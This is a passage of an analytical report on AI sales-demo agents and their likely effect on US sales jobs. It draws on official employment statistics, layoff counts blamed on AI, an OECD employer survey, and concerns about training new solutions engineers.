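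*My industry wants you to gut your sales team* (Bennaceur, 2026) describes a company that plans to double its sales team. Bennaceur sells AI to sales teams and argues that companies should use it to make their next hire more likely to succeed. His business benefits if companies keep hiring salespeople, and a plan to hire is weaker evidence than hires already made. But the example is plausible, because a company whose salespeople become more productive may want more of them.

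### What official employment figures show

US statistics have no separate category for demo specialists or sales development representatives. The closest categories are sales engineers and sales representatives of services. The latter is a broad group that includes people who sell telephone contracts and consulting.

| US occupation | Earlier count | Latest count | Change | Projected change, 2025–35 |
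|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales engineers | 56,800 (2024) | 51,600 (2025) | −9% | +2.8% |
| Sales representatives of services | 1,142,020 (May 2023) | 1,256,010 (May 2025) | +10% | +2.7% |

The earlier figure for sales engineers comes from O*NET OnLine's *Utah Employment Trends*, which also gives the previous official growth forecast of 6%. The counts of services representatives come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* and its May 2025 tables (2026). WageDex's *Sales Representatives, Wholesale and Manufacturing, Technical and Scientific Products Job Outlook* (2026) gives the latest official projections.

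Demo agents can't explain much of the fall among sales engineers, because only 6% of them, or roughly 3,100 people, worked for software publishers in 2025. Far more sold equipment for wholesalers and manufacturers. The count of services representatives stops in May 2025, before Supersonik announced its agent and before Sable was reportedly founded. These figures are therefore most useful as a baseline for later years.

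The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects modest growth in both occupations. It expects strong demand for sales engineers who sell software and hardware, but says AI may limit growth in the occupation as a whole. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) forecast a 1.4% decline across all sales occupations by 2035, partly because of AI tools in the sales process. The Bureau generally adjusts for new technology only when it has convincing evidence of lasting change, so its forecasts would be slow to reflect a sudden improvement in AI agents.

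Customer service jobs may show the effects of AI agents earlier, since companies began using the agents there sooner. The number of US customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald. Some of that decline may be due to offshoring or better websites. Jobs in business sales could also be safer. On the forecasting site Metaculus' *Services Sales Representatives* page, one professional forecaster expects AI to have less effect on salespeople who deal with businesses or expensive products.

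### Why layoff counts are unreliable

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. The bank sees pressure on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of tech. Its count includes only announced cuts, not hiring freezes or jobs left unfilled after someone leaves, so Vercel's change from ten inbound staff to one would add nothing to the total.

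The count can also be too high. An announced cut may never happen, and a company may prefer to blame AI for a cut caused by weak sales. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas keeps a separate count, has pointed out that companies may be moving a job's budget to AI whether or not AI can do the work.

Whether a layoff is counted as a job lost to AI may depend on the source used. In August 2026, Salesforce was cutting 133 jobs in Washington State and San Francisco. Its official filings didn't mention AI, but its chief executive, Marc Benioff, credited AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round*.

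The monthly figures also change too quickly to reflect changes in what AI can do. Challenger's count of job cuts blamed on AI fell from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November, according to International Business Times UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). A few large announcements, or a change in the explanations employers prefer, could easily cause such swings.

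The OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries avoids part of this problem because it also covered companies that don't use AI. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reported that 11% of the employers using AI had cut staff in the past year and 39% had added staff. Among those not using it, 12% had cut staff. Growing companies may be quicker to adopt AI, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI is harmless, but it is hard to reconcile with large job losses so far.

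### Where would the next solutions engineers learn?

In the same survey, 47% of employers who said AI had played some part in their staff cuts reported that inexperienced workers had suffered more, while 9% reported the opposite. These employers made up only 1.7% of all the companies using AI. Goldman Sachs also found particular pressure on junior job-seekers in affected industries, and weaker hiring in software publishing, the industry that Sable sells to. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, employers were neither hiring nor firing many people in 2026, and Goldman expects another year of this. That makes it hard for newcomers to find work, though people who already have jobs are fairly safe.

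Sales development is a common first job in software sales. People in it hear the same questions hundreds of times and learn which ones signal a serious buyer. Some later give demos as account executives or, if they have technical skill, as solutions engineers. Other solutions engineers start as software developers, so companies could still find some if sales development jobs disappeared, but developers usually have less practice with customers.

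New sales engineers typically train by joining an experienced colleague and watching her deal with buyers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They can then practise on routine demos, where a mistake does little harm. If Aidan takes the routine demos, a trainee's first call might be with a large buyer who has a difficult technical problem.

Trainees could study recordings of Aidan's calls, but watching them is no substitute for having to answer an impatient buyer. They could also check the transcripts for false promises, though they would need to know the product well to spot one. AI can coach people directly too. The Next Web reported that Boston Consulting Group has an AI agent called Jamie, meant for internal coaching, that learns from a company's best and worst sellers.

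A vendor could reserve some routine demos for trainees. If a human demo costs $67 and one by Aidan costs $20, reserving 200 a year costs about $9,400 extra. That is affordable, but the trainee may leave for a competitor as soon as she is good at the job. Each company might therefore prefer to hire people others have trained, and the industry could end up with too few trained presenters.

Sable would eventually have the same problem, because the Brain draws on a client's best salespeople. Aidan may learn from its own calls, but after a major change to the product, somebody still has to work out how to explain it to buyers.
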